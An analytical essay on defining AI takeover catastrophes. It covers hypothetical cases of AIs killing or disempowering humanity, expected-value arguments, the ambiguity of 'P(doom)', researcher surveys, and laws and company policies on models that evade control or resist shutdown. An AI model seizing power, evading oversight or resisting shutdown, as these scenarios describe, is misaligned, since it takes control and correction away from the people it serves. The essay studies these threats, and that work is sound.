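In case E, humanity dies out after a takeover, and we assume that the AIs' civilisation flourishes, so doubts about whether the AIs are sentient don't apply. If their civilisation is about as good as ours would have been, someone who cares only about total well-being should conclude, looking back, that little of the future's value was lost. Someone who thinks human survival is most of what makes the future valuable should call the outcome an existential catastrophe.

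Definitions based on extinction also disagree about case E. *Homo sapiens* is extinct, but intelligent, sentient life from Earth is not, so the case does not meet Greaves's improved version of the definition. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, use "human civilization" broadly enough to include civilisations led by machines that people engineered, so that they don't have to keep deciding whether a distant future is still human. In their terms, human civilisation survives in case E without any humans.

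If catastrophes are defined by the number of deaths, whether case E counts as a global catastrophe depends on how humanity died out. If the AIs killed everyone, it counts by any threshold, just as case A does. If people lived out their lives and had fewer and fewer children, it might not. Barnett thinks the main reason to regret human extinction from AI would be the deaths of everyone alive, although he doesn't consider those deaths far worse than the same billions of people dying of old age over several decades.

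Humanity has also permanently lost control in case E. Deciding whether this loss is existential in itself involves judging "whose interests are represented", a point *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes about disempowerment in general. If only human interests count, nobody is left to represent them, but if the AIs' interests count as well, their civilisation may govern itself as fully as ours did.

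People living through the takeover could not know it would turn out this way. If they shared Christiano's guess, they could reasonably call the takeover an existential catastrophe with α set at one half. A later observer who cared only about well-being could still correctly say that the future had lost very little.

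## Whether the category changes what should be done

The four definitions of catastrophe agree on some of the six cases and disagree on others. In the table, a global catastrophe means 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, and an existential catastrophe is defined by Greaves's formula with α set to one half. "Fact" marks a verdict that depends on a fact not given in the case, and "value" marks one that depends on a moral judgement.

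| Case | Global catastrophe | Existential catastrophe | Permanent loss of human control | Suffering catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: everyone dies | yes | fact and value: what the AIs build afterwards, and what it is worth | yes | fact: whether the AIs create suffering minds |
| B: failed takeover, 50 million deaths | yes | no | no | no |
| C: comfort without influence | no | value: how much self-government matters | yes | no |
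| D: vast numbers of suffering minds | fact: whether people die | fact and value: how many happy minds there are, and how heavily suffering counts | fact: whether the takeover lasts | yes |
| E: humanity dies out, AIs flourish | fact: how humanity dies out | value: whether human survival matters in itself | yes | no |
| F: a small group rules for ever | fact: how violent the seizure is | fact and value: how the group rules, and how much self-government matters | value: whether rule by a few people is human control | fact: how the group treats other minds |

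The descriptions of the cases settle only half of the 24 verdicts. The existential column is the most contested and has a definite answer only for case B. More evidence could fill in the entries marked "fact", but people could still disagree about the others even if they knew everything that happened.

People deciding what to fund or forbid today do not know which of these cases lies ahead, if any. In practice, they need to know whether the four definitions favour different measures.

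### How the categories overlap

MichaelA drew three Venn diagrams because people often equate one kind of catastrophe with another, or treat one as a subset of the other. The simplest diagram divides existential catastrophes into extinction and "failed continuation", in which humanity survives but loses its long-term potential.

Another diagram adds global catastrophes, which overlap with existential ones. Extinction belongs to both categories. Case B is a global catastrophe but not an existential one, because civilisation recovers. Some existential catastrophes are not global ones, because they involve no sudden rise in deaths or economic damage. The clearest examples are what Ord calls desired dystopias, which many of the people living at the time want. People might lock in a single fundamentalist religion, or deliberately replace themselves with machines that turn out to feel nothing.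 Case C is also existential but not global for anyone who thinks a good future requires self-government, although the people in it didn't choose it.

Some researchers still define existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) does this, but its definition of catastrophic risk covers severe disruption of the global social and political order as well as millions of deaths. That makes the classification more defensible than it looks, because a bloodless AI takeover would surely count as such a disruption. However, a dystopia that people drifted into contentedly over a century might not, so an agency that looked for existential threats only among violent or disruptive events could miss it.

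The last diagram adds suffering catastrophes. Some of these are neither global nor existential, because the victims aren't human and the future is otherwise close to the best that humanity could have achieved. A flourishing civilisation that kept a small fraction of its software workers in misery might be an example. A reader asked why MichaelA had classed a decision to lock in vast nonhuman suffering as an existential catastrophe. MichaelA answered that a future with that much suffering is probably not close to the best possible one, so locking it in destroys most of humanity's potential. The classification of such cases therefore depends on how much suffering a nearly ideal future could contain.

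### Why preventing takeover appeals to almost everyone

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt writes that on typical worldviews, your actions probably shouldn't depend much on whether you expect a takeover to kill 25 or 90 per cent of people, or on whether it has a 10 or 90 per cent chance of causing extinction. Even if everyone survived, people would have lost their power, and the long-term future would probably be much less good.

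With 8 billion people alive, a programme that lowers the chance of a takeover by one percentage point saves 20 million lives in expectation if a takeover would kill a quarter of the population, and 72 million if it would kill 90 per cent. Either figure would justify a very large budget. The difference between the two hardly matters to someone who cares mainly about the long-term future.

Preventing a takeover is worthwhile under all four definitions, since it avoids the deaths and the loss of control, probably protects the value of the future, and removes one possible cause of enormous suffering. The same precautions often work against disasters of very different sizes. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sorts losses of control into "deviation" (some harm, easily contained), "bounded" (great damage that people can contain with difficulty) and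 "strict" (permanent and as severe as possible, such as extinction). These grades are meant to help governments choose between strategies, but much of the playbook's advice applies to all three, such as examining high-stakes uses of AI especially carefully and giving each system only the tools and permissions it needs. For example, an AI that schedules maintenance at a power station is less likely to cause a blackout or help with a takeover if it can't operate the equipment. The grade matters more for emergency planning, because a plan is useful only if there are people left to carry it out.

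In a forum *Discussion Thread* (2025) on whether to prioritize preventing extinction, Peter Wildeford wrote that human extinction is very hard to bring about, and that much ordinary policy work on global catastrophic risks also deals with many other threats.

The agreement has limits. A government could make an AI takeover less likely by giving a small committee control of all advanced AI, but that would make case F more likely. Someone who values self-government should hesitate over such a plan, while someone who counts only deaths might accept it. People worried mainly about suffering may also see less benefit in keeping humans in charge, because humans could mistreat artificial minds too.

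### When measures compete for the same money

The definitions matter more when people have to choose between measures. Suppose a takeover is 10 per cent likely and would kill half of the 8 billion people alive. The expected death toll is

0.10 × 4 billion = 400 million.

Lowering the probability of takeover to 9 per cent saves 40 million lives in expectation. Halving the number of deaths if a takeover happens, without making takeover less likely, saves 200 million. If the two measures cost the same, someone who judges them by the number of deaths should choose the second. But the second may do almost nothing for the long-term future, because the extra survivors would live under AIs that decided what happened to the rest of the universe.

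A third measure might aim at the worst suffering. For example, researchers could try to make AIs less willing to carry out threats to create miserable minds, in case some of those AIs later escape human control. Say that a future led by people is worth 1, that one takeover in 20 leads to a future of mass suffering worth −*w*, and that every other takeover leads to a future worth 0. Lowering the chance of takeover by one percentage point then gains

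0.01 × (1 + 0.05*w*),

since it replaces a takeover with a future led by people. Halving the chance that a takeover leads to mass suffering gains

0.10 × 0.025 × *w* = 0.0025*w*.

The table compares the three measures for someone who thinks the suffering future is as bad as the human one is good (*w* = 1) and for someone who thinks it is ten times as bad (*w* = 10).

| Measure | Expected lives saved | Long-term value gained, *w* = 1 | Long-term value gained, *w* = 10 |
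|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the chance of takeover from 10 to 9 per cent | 40 million | 0.0105 | 0.015 |
| Halve the deaths in a takeover | 200 million | about 0 | about 0 |
| Halve the chance that a takeover leads to mass suffering | about 0 | 0.0025 | 0.025 |

Each measure is best in one column. Preventing mass suffering ranks above preventing takeover when *w* is greater than 5. Someone who cares about human control for its own sake should always choose to prevent takeover, because neither of the other measures leaves people with more power.

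These numbers are consistent with Greenblatt. If a takeover would kill 90 per cent of people instead of half, preventing it would save 72 million lives and halving the deaths would save 360 million, so the ratio is still one to five. The choice is therefore the same however many people would die, but it can reverse for someone who doesn't think deaths are what matters.

Real measures are harder to separate by whether they prevent deaths or loss of control. Greenblatt points out that measures which don't stop a takeover in the long run could still reduce deaths from failed attempts. Better defences against pandemics would do this and would also take away one of the weapons an AI might use to seize power. They could therefore appeal to people with either concern.

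Helping civilisation recover from a failed attempt also serves more than one aim. In case B, emergency food and spare parts for the power grid would save lives whatever happened in the long term. They could also protect the long-term future. In a forum discussion of disasters that set civilisation back by a century, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that even a ten-year setback could force people to repeat much of the dangerous period in which they first build advanced AI. If there is a 10 per cent chance of such a setback, and repeating the period carries another 10 per cent chance of takeover, the setback adds

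0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

to the total risk. Eliminating it would then do as much for the long-term future as lowering the original chance of takeover from 10 to 9 per cent.

How dangerous the repeat would be depends on what people remember. Cotton-Barratt first thought the main concern was that survivors would lose more knowledge about making AI safe than about making it powerful. He later wondered whether they might be better off keeping their knowledge of how to build powerful AI, since it would make useful safety research easier. The answer affects what should go in an archive meant to survive a disaster.

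### Parfit's comparison and AI takeover

Most people seem to disagree with Parfit's view that losing the last 1 per cent of humanity would make a greater difference than losing the first 99. The Psychologist reports a study in which researchers asked members of the British public to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people and one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter thought the difference between the two catastrophes was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and the smaller one, although almost 80 per cent of participants thought extinction would be bad.

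The disagreement affects how much people should spend on a refuge. Suppose a shelter would almost certainly save 10,000 people in a war that killed everyone else. Someone who counts only deaths would value it at 10,000 lives and might prefer to spend the money on hospitals. Parfit would also count the billions of people who might descend from the survivors.

His reasoning doesn't carry over directly to an AI takeover. In a forum comment, the philosopher William MacAskill writes that humans survive in most futures where AI disempowers them, and that in essentially all of those futures AI still spreads to the stars. He concludes that AI safety is about who guides the future, not whether there is a long-term future.

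If he is right, people who care about the long term should see the greatest difference between no takeover and a takeover that everyone survives. Whether the AIs then kill people matters enormously to the potential victims, but much less to what happens in the rest of the galaxy. Someone who counts deaths should instead see the greatest difference between a takeover that everyone survives and one that kills people. A shelter is a good response to Parfit's nuclear war, and perhaps to a failed takeover, but it would do little to restore human control after a successful one.

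### Thorstad's challenge

Greaves gives a common argument for making existential risks a top priority: with so much at stake, even a tiny reduction in their probability could have very high expected value. Many people who accept this argument also think the risk is very high. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that high risk tends to weaken the argument.

His simplest model, based on work by Ord, gives every century of human existence the same value *v* and the same chance *r* of ending in extinction. The expected value of the future is

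*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

The future is worth four centuries of human life if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and nearly a thousand centuries if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose people can reduce the risk in the present century by a fraction *f*, so that the probability of extinction falls by *fr*. Surviving the century is worth *v*/*r*, counting the century itself and everything that might follow. The gain is therefore

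*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The answer does not depend on the level of risk. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but it also means that something else will probably end humanity soon afterwards, and the two effects cancel out. If takeover is the only danger and people lower its probability from 10 to 9 per cent, they gain a tenth of a century, or the equivalent of ten years of life for all humanity, which is a large benefit but not an astronomical one. Thorstad notes that reducing the risk by a trillionth would gain only a trillionth of a century, and that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

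Some changes to the model make reducing risk more valuable, though not always by much. Even if value grew so fast that the hundredth century was worth 10,000 times as much as the present one, reducing a 20 per cent risk by a tenth would be worth less than five times as much as the present century. Thorstad thinks the best way to save the argument is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives.

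For this to work, the dangerous period has to be short and the later risk tiny. Thorstad again considers reducing a 20 per cent risk by a tenth, but now assumes that the risk eventually falls to 0.01 per cent per century. The reduction is worth 160 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries, three centuries if it lasts twenty, and only a tenth of a century if it lasts fifty. He compares this to a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. It makes sense for that person to spend heavily on surviving if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

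Many people who worry about AI would reply that AI could end the danger. *Charting the precipice* describes the view that aligned AI would deal with most other existential threats and allow civilisation to spread beyond the Earth. Thorstad sets the AI version of the argument aside in his paper because it raises too many further questions. In *Epistemics*, a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, he argues that the time of perils hypothesis is implausible to begin with and that nobody has offered enough evidence for it.

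He is right to ask for more evidence. A risk of 0.01 per cent per century means civilisation would last a million years on average, far longer than any human institution has. But anyone who thinks AIs could hold power for millions of years after a takeover already believes AI can make a civilisation extremely stable, so it would be odd for them to dismiss the possibility that aligned AI could do the same.

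In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) adds that common calculations ignore background risk (the chance that something else destroys the future anyway) and changes in population. If his criticisms are correct, people who care about the long term have less reason to rank a small reduction in takeover risk above everything else. The criticisms don't affect the 40 million expected lives saved in the earlier example, because that figure counts only people who are already alive.

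### Futures between the best and the worst

In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (January 2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi give another reason to question the priority given to existential risk. They criticise what Bostrom called "Maxipok", the principle that people trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

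In one thought experiment, terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would reduce that chance to zero, but it would lock in authoritarian control and make all of future civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. Under maxipok, the rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, the world government is the better choice, because a 5 per cent loss is far too small to be such a catastrophe. Yet the world government has the lower expected value. If a surviving civilisation would otherwise be worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it.

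MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of an action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if people do avoid it. The subscript *b* stands for doing nothing in particular and *x* for the action. The change in expected value is

(*P*ₓ − *P*_b)*K*_b + *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*_b).

The first term is the action's "existential impact" and the second its "trajectory impact". For the world government, this gives

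(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04.

Maxipok is based only on the first term. That would be reasonable if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, with no way to reach anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and examine three arguments for it.

One is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually discover what is right and move towards the best possible future. But an immortal dictator might learn what is right and not care, or avoid hearing the arguments. Another is that value has a low upper limit, so most surviving civilisations would come close to it. But suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit, so futures could still range from good to extremely bad. Finally, the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than almost any other, which would make other futures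 nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this.

Even if the last argument is correct, different groups might divide up space and use their shares differently. If one group controlled 30 per cent of all resources and used them in the best way, the future could have about 30 per cent of the highest possible value. MacAskill and Assadi also think such divisions could last, because the enormous distances between star systems may make them easy to defend. A small change in who holds power when space settlement begins could therefore matter for as long as civilisation exists.

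Someone might defend a narrower priority by arguing that the effects of everything except the end of civilisation fade with time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this would justify protecting the survival of civilisation, but not work on AI alignment, since a civilisation run by AIs would survive even if humans didn't. They also reject the premise, because they think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

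They recommend that people who care about the long term work on "grand challenges", where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth. Examples include the rights of digital minds and the rules for settling space. *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the paper, adds that none of this makes reducing existential risk less valuable in absolute terms.

With the earlier numbers, lowering the chance of takeover from 10 to 9 per cent gains 0.01 if every takeover leads to a worthless future. Making the future just over 1 per cent better in the 90 per cent of cases without a takeover would gain about as much, since 0.90 × 0.011 ≈ 0.01. It is unclear whether anyone knows how to make the whole future 1 per cent better.

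Cotton-Barratt's main point in his reply on the Effective Altruism Forum is that Maxipok is a rule of thumb, so showing that it sometimes gives the wrong answer doesn't refute it. He argues that a critic needs to show that some other rule would usually work better. He thinks MacAskill and Assadi offer useful suggestions but don't argue that following them would do more good in expectation than following Maxipok.

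Cotton-Barratt also finds a weaker form of Dichotomy much more plausible than the one they attack. In this version, most lock-ins that would lead away from the best futures leave less than a tenth of the value otherwise possible. Such lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes, so anyone following Maxipok would already try to prevent them. He accepts some exceptions, such as a universe divided equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

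His reply persuasively defends Maxipok as a rough guide, especially since people with very different ideals can agree to avoid disaster more easily than they can agree on an ideal future. It doesn't justify treating existential risk as the only priority, because the weaker Dichotomy is no better established than the stronger one, and the world government example shows that a safer future can be a worse one. The same problem would arise if a government proposed to prevent an AI takeover by taking permanent control of all advanced AI. People judging that proposal would need to estimate how much worse the government's rule would make the future, as well as how much risk it would remove.

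## How precise a definition has to be

How precise a definition has to be depends on its purpose. People can follow a rule of thumb such as Maxipok without knowing exactly how bad an event must be to count as an existential catastrophe, but a court deciding whether a company has broken the law needs a much clearer line. For much research on AI takeover, it is enough to have a *working definition* that serves the stated purpose and leaves some borderline cases undecided.

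### Clear cases and borderline ones

Several people who defined these terms deliberately left the boundaries vague. Bostrom and Cirkovic saw no need yet for an exact cut-off. Greaves's formula leaves α, the fraction of value that an event must destroy, somewhat vague. She thinks this is desirable because the idea of an existential catastrophe is vague in the same way.

A vague boundary still leaves many clear cases. Nobody can name the minute when dusk becomes night, but everyone agrees that noon is day and midnight is night. An event that destroys 97 per cent of the value at stake is an existential catastrophe whether α is 50 or 90 per cent. Case B from the earlier example, which destroyed only 2 per cent, isn't one at either threshold. People who disagree about α can therefore agree that the first event is the one to prevent.

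This is less comforting if an AI takeover is itself a borderline case, as it would be if Christiano's guess about the value of AI successors is right.

Fixing α would not necessarily settle whether an unaligned AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe. Greaves notes that some philosophers think a body of evidence permits only one set of probabilities. If they are wrong, the answer may be yes on some reasonable readings of the evidence and no on others. Suppose α is exactly 50 per cent and the evidence supports any estimate of the loss between 45 and 60 per cent. Two careful people with the same evidence and values could then give opposite answers.

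Exact numbers also have drawbacks. Bostrom and Cirkovic warn against "misplaced scientism", or studying only the risks that suit rigorous methods. They think this would leave out many of the largest dangers. A definition of AI catastrophe based only on what statisticians can count would have the same problem, because it would give more weight to power cuts than to the loss of self-government.

Numbers can go out of date too. The forum essay *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* uses Covid as an example. The pandemic caused about 6 million confirmed deaths, probably more than 20 million deaths in total, and over $10 trillion in economic losses. It passes the 10 million mark only if unconfirmed deaths are included. The essay expresses uncertainty about whether people who study these risks consider Covid a global catastrophe.

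The dollar figure is even less stable. The world economy had grown about 2.5-fold in twenty years. If it kept up that pace for a century, it would grow by a factor of

2.5⁵ ≈ 98,

and a loss of $10 trillion would then be as small a share of the economy as a loss of about $100 billion is now. That is only ten times the damage of the earthquake that Bostrom and Cirkovic gave as an example of something too small to count. A threshold set as a share of output would avoid this problem.

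### One word for several events

The main objection to loose terms is that people can disagree without noticing. Greaves accepts a vague α, but still writes that "Unclarity is no friend of fruitful discussion." The word "doom" causes the most trouble. People interested in AI risk often compare their "P(doom)", the probability that AI leads to some terrible outcome, without saying which outcome they mean. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* lists AI takeover, human extinction, extinction caused by a takeover, and the loss of all future value as possible meanings, and expects their probabilities to be quite different.

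Risk estimates could differ widely depending on the definition, as Vladimir Nesov shows in *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* (2025). Suppose AIs leave humanity the Solar System and keep the rest of the roughly 4 billion galaxies within reach. Many people would not call this doom, since nobody has to die and life might be pleasant. Nesov counts it as an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, because humanity has permanently lost almost everything it could have had. Someone could therefore put the chance of doom at 20 per cent and the chance of existential catastrophe at 90 to 98 per cent.

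The table shows three invented people who use the word differently.

| | Extinction | Permanent disempowerment without extinction | Neither | Stated P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who counts only extinction as doom | 20% | 75% | 5% | 20% |
| Ben, who counts both | 5% | 15% | 80% | 20% |
| Chloe, who counts both | 50% | 45% | 5% | 95% |

Ana and Ben state the same number, although Ben expects things to go well and Ana does not. Ana and Chloe agree that there is a 95 per cent chance that humanity will lose its power for good and differ only on how likely people are to survive, although they seem to disagree widely.

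The "motte and bailey" in Nesov's title is a way of arguing in which someone makes a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. A low P(doom) is fairly easy to defend if doom means only the most extreme outcomes, but listeners may come away with the much bolder claim that humanity will probably keep its future. Nesov mentions an interview in which Ben Mann of the AI company Anthropic put his "x-risk" at 0 to 10 per cent. That estimate would be unusual if he meant existential risk in Bostrom's sense, but much more ordinary if he meant extinction.

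Pessimists can do the same. Someone in Chloe's position may announce a P(doom) of 95 per cent and let the audience assume this means human extinction, while privately thinking extinction is only 50 per cent likely.

Nesov proposes dropping "doom" and stating how likely one thinks permanent disempowerment is. Giving separate figures for extinction and existential catastrophe would also work, since most of the gap between them is disempowerment. Extreme estimates, such as a 97 per cent chance of extinction or a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe, are clear without this because they leave hardly any probability for disempowerment.

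Nesov's readers did not agree on the other terms either. Several wanted "existential risk" to mean a risk to people's existence, as it does in ordinary English. One pointed out that when people call a war existential for a country, they mean it could destroy the country, not limit its growth. Another thought that AIs leaving humans the Solar System need not be an existential catastrophe even in Bostrom's sense, because his definition refers to intelligent life from Earth, which would include the AIs. A third had taken "doom" to include the death of a tenth of humanity, which would make doom *more* likely than existential catastrophe for anyone who thinks civilisation could recover.

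People also disagreed about how large the loss must be. One commenter counts a future as an existential catastrophe only if more than 99.999 per cent of humanity's potential is gone, since a future with 1 per cent of that potential could still be wonderful. The commenter suggests measuring bad futures on an absolute scale. One unit would be the value of the happiest billion human lives in 2024, and any future worth 1,000 units or less would count as terrible.

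The suggestion avoids having to estimate the best possible future, but it gives very different verdicts. Bostrom's estimate for a humanity that never leaves Earth was 10¹⁶ further lives. If those lives were as happy as the ones in the unit, they would be worth

10¹⁶ ÷ 10⁹ = 10⁷ units,

or ten thousand times the limit. People who kept only the Earth would be well clear of catastrophe on the absolute scale. On the percentage scale they might have lost nearly everything, because even the whole Solar System is one star among perhaps 4 × 10²⁰ in the reachable galaxies.

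Some commenters thought these distinctions were pointless because an AI that took most of the universe would be very unlikely to spare people. Nesov replied that a word's meaning should not depend on the speaker's forecast, since people with different forecasts need the word to talk to each other. He is right, because if "doom" means extinction to someone who expects extinction and disempowerment to someone who expects disempowerment, they cannot use the word to state their disagreement.

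*Quick polls on AGI doom* (2025), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked readers to choose the mildest scenario they would still call doom. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. From worst to mildest, the scenarios included a suffering catastrophe, extinction, a thousand people kept in a space station for ever, a bloodless takeover with rapidly rising human welfare, and a world that was merely more unequal. About 80 per cent of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom.

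The sample is tiny and self-selected, and later questions had only 5 to 12 answers, so the poll is weak evidence of how common each usage is. But it does show that people who read the same forum use the word differently. One participant gave a 15 per cent chance of mass loss of life and a 60 per cent chance of disempowerment without it. This person's P(doom) is 15 per cent on the majority's usage and 75 per cent if disempowerment also counts.

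The poll also shows why a single scale from mild to severe doesn't work well. It placed a takeover that kills a tenth of humanity next to a catastrophe that kills as many but leaves people in charge, and ranked bloodless takeovers as milder than both. Someone who cares most about self-government would rank any permanent takeover as worse than a disaster people recover from. The poll's author acknowledged that not everyone would agree with the order. Separate questions about deaths, control and suffering would avoid the need for a single order.

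### Asking researchers

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. Its 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents who had all published at leading AI conferences or journals. The median answer to one question was a 5 per cent probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

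As the forum poll notes, this wording does not separate disempowerment from extinction. Ana and Ben, from the table above, would answer 95 and 20 per cent, a difference that did not show in their P(doom) figures. But someone who expected only extinction and someone who expected only disempowerment could give the same answer. Respondents might also interpret "similarly" differently. One who thinks case C is much less bad than extinction might leave it out, while another might include it because people never regain power.

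AI Impacts also asked a different group of respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. This is narrower, because it leaves out disasters in which the AI obeys its users, so the probability should be lower or the same. But the median was 10 per cent, twice the median for the broader question. The respondents weren't necessarily inconsistent, since each answered only one of the two questions. Mentioning a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Whatever the reason, changing a few words shifted the median as much as many real differences of opinion would.

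In another question, respondents divided 100 per cent between five outcomes of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. The median for the extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent. A takeover that made everyone richer has no obvious place on this scale. Many people who care about the long-term future would call it an existential catastrophe, as the forum poll's author notes, but a respondent thinking about living standards could put it among the good outcomes.

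Respondents would still misunderstand some clearer questions, because they differ in what they know. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that power and resources help with almost any goal. An expert who has not heard of it may take "disempowerment" to mean job losses or dependence on technology. Anyone writing a survey about takeover should therefore describe the event in a sentence or two before asking how likely it is.

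It could then ask for the chance of a takeover by a given date and, if one happens, the chances that it kills at least 10 million people, that it kills everyone, and that people ever regain power. Readers could combine the answers to fit their own definition of catastrophe, so nobody would have to agree on what "doom" means.

### Questions that events can settle

Forecasts need more precise definitions than opinion surveys, because someone has to be able to check later whether the event happened. For its 2022 tournament on existential risk, the Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. The table gives the median probabilities for disasters caused by AI before 2100.

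| Group | AI catastrophe | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.1% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since the tournament ended shortly before the release of ChatGPT. They still show how much a definition matters. Within each group, the median estimate for catastrophe was four to six times the one for extinction. That gap is not much smaller than the gap between the groups, where the experts' medians were six to eight times the superforecasters'.

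The cut-off of 5,000 people is arbitrary but useful. If a takeover left 8,000 survivors in an enclosure, judges could count them and agree that extinction had not occurred. A bloodless takeover would meet neither definition, so a forecaster who was certain that case C would happen could correctly answer zero to both questions.

The Institute later brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical of the danger, and used a broader definition. An existential catastrophe now included an unrecoverable collapse, in which, for at least a million years, either world output stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below 1 million. In results published in 2024, the concerned group gave a median probability of 20 per cent for such a catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12 per cent.

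This definition is precise, but nobody could check the collapse part within a human lifetime. It also excludes case C, because the economy is doing well. When the Institute asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, including very low well-being and a large fall in population, the medians were 40 per cent for the concerned and 30 per cent for the sceptics. Much of the disagreement between the two groups was about how soon the harm would come and what form it would take, which a single figure for 2100 could not show.

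A forecaster needs signs of takeover that observers could check within a few years, and they could not check permanence that soon. A forecaster could instead ask whether, by a given date, an AI system will have controlled a country's government against its officials' wishes for at least six months. This would be far less than a takeover of civilisation, but judges could determine whether it had happened, and the answer would be evidence about whether a larger takeover was likely.

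### Laws and company policies

In December 2022, the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a defence bill. The act defines a global catastrophic risk as a risk of events that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale, and an existential risk as the potential for human extinction. Neither definition includes a figure for deaths or damage. The act required the government to assess these risks, and officials can decide what to study without an exact boundary. RAND's 2024 assessment for the government covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes and asteroids.

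Laws that impose duties on companies are more exact. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they deal with "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it, or evading the control of its developer or user.

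The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 had a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after she and legislators agreed to amend it to bring it closer to California's law.

California's figure for deaths and injuries is 200,000 times smaller than Bostrom and Cirkovic's example of 10 million deaths. Researchers want to pick out the worst events in history, while legislators want companies to take precautions well before such an event. An AI that could kill 50 people by evading control may be an early version of one that could kill millions. But "catastrophic" now covers both a train crash and the Black Death, so someone who reads that a company has assessed its "catastrophic risks" needs to know which definition the company is using.

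Exact legal limits also create disputes about what to count. Bostrom and Cirkovic remark that the number of past catastrophes depends on how one divides history's misfortunes into separate events. The phrase "single incident" has the same problem. If an AI causes ten accidents in ten hospitals and each kills six people, whether the law applies depends on whether a court treats them as one incident or ten.

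The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets no minimum number of deaths for the risks it covers. It lists four that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code comes closer than the other texts to treating control as important regardless of how many people die.

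AI companies have used higher figures in their policies. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, described catastrophic risks as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI directly causes and that would not have happened without it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 uses almost the same figures for "severe harm", but counts grave injuries as well as deaths. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, gives no figure for severe harm, but covers misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

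The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI companies signed in September 2026, instead sets out four layers of voluntary safeguards: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The controls cover alignment and cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. Mascellino reports no threshold for catastrophe and no mention of takeover.

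The White House accord may not need a precise definition of catastrophe yet, because companies can monitor their models without first deciding how many deaths make a catastrophe. That would change if the measures became law, as the accord allows, and a regulator had to punish a company for failing to prevent one. The accord's title also shows why definitions need checking, since "super intelligence" there means AI in general, not only superintelligence in the researchers' sense, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

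The table compares the texts.

| Text | Level of harm | Loss of control or takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act (2022) | a setback to civilisation worldwide; extinction for existential risk | not named |
| SB 53 (in force 2026) | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage or loss | evading control counts if it could cause this harm |
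| RAISE Act (as passed in June 2025) | at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | covers crimes by an AI acting without meaningful human intervention |
| EU code of practice (2025) | no minimum number of deaths | names loss of control |
| Anthropic's policy (2023) | thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | includes a model that escapes during internal use |
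| OpenAI's framework (2025) | thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | tracks AI self-improvement, partly because it could make control harder |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | severe harm, with no number | includes models that resist direction or shutdown |
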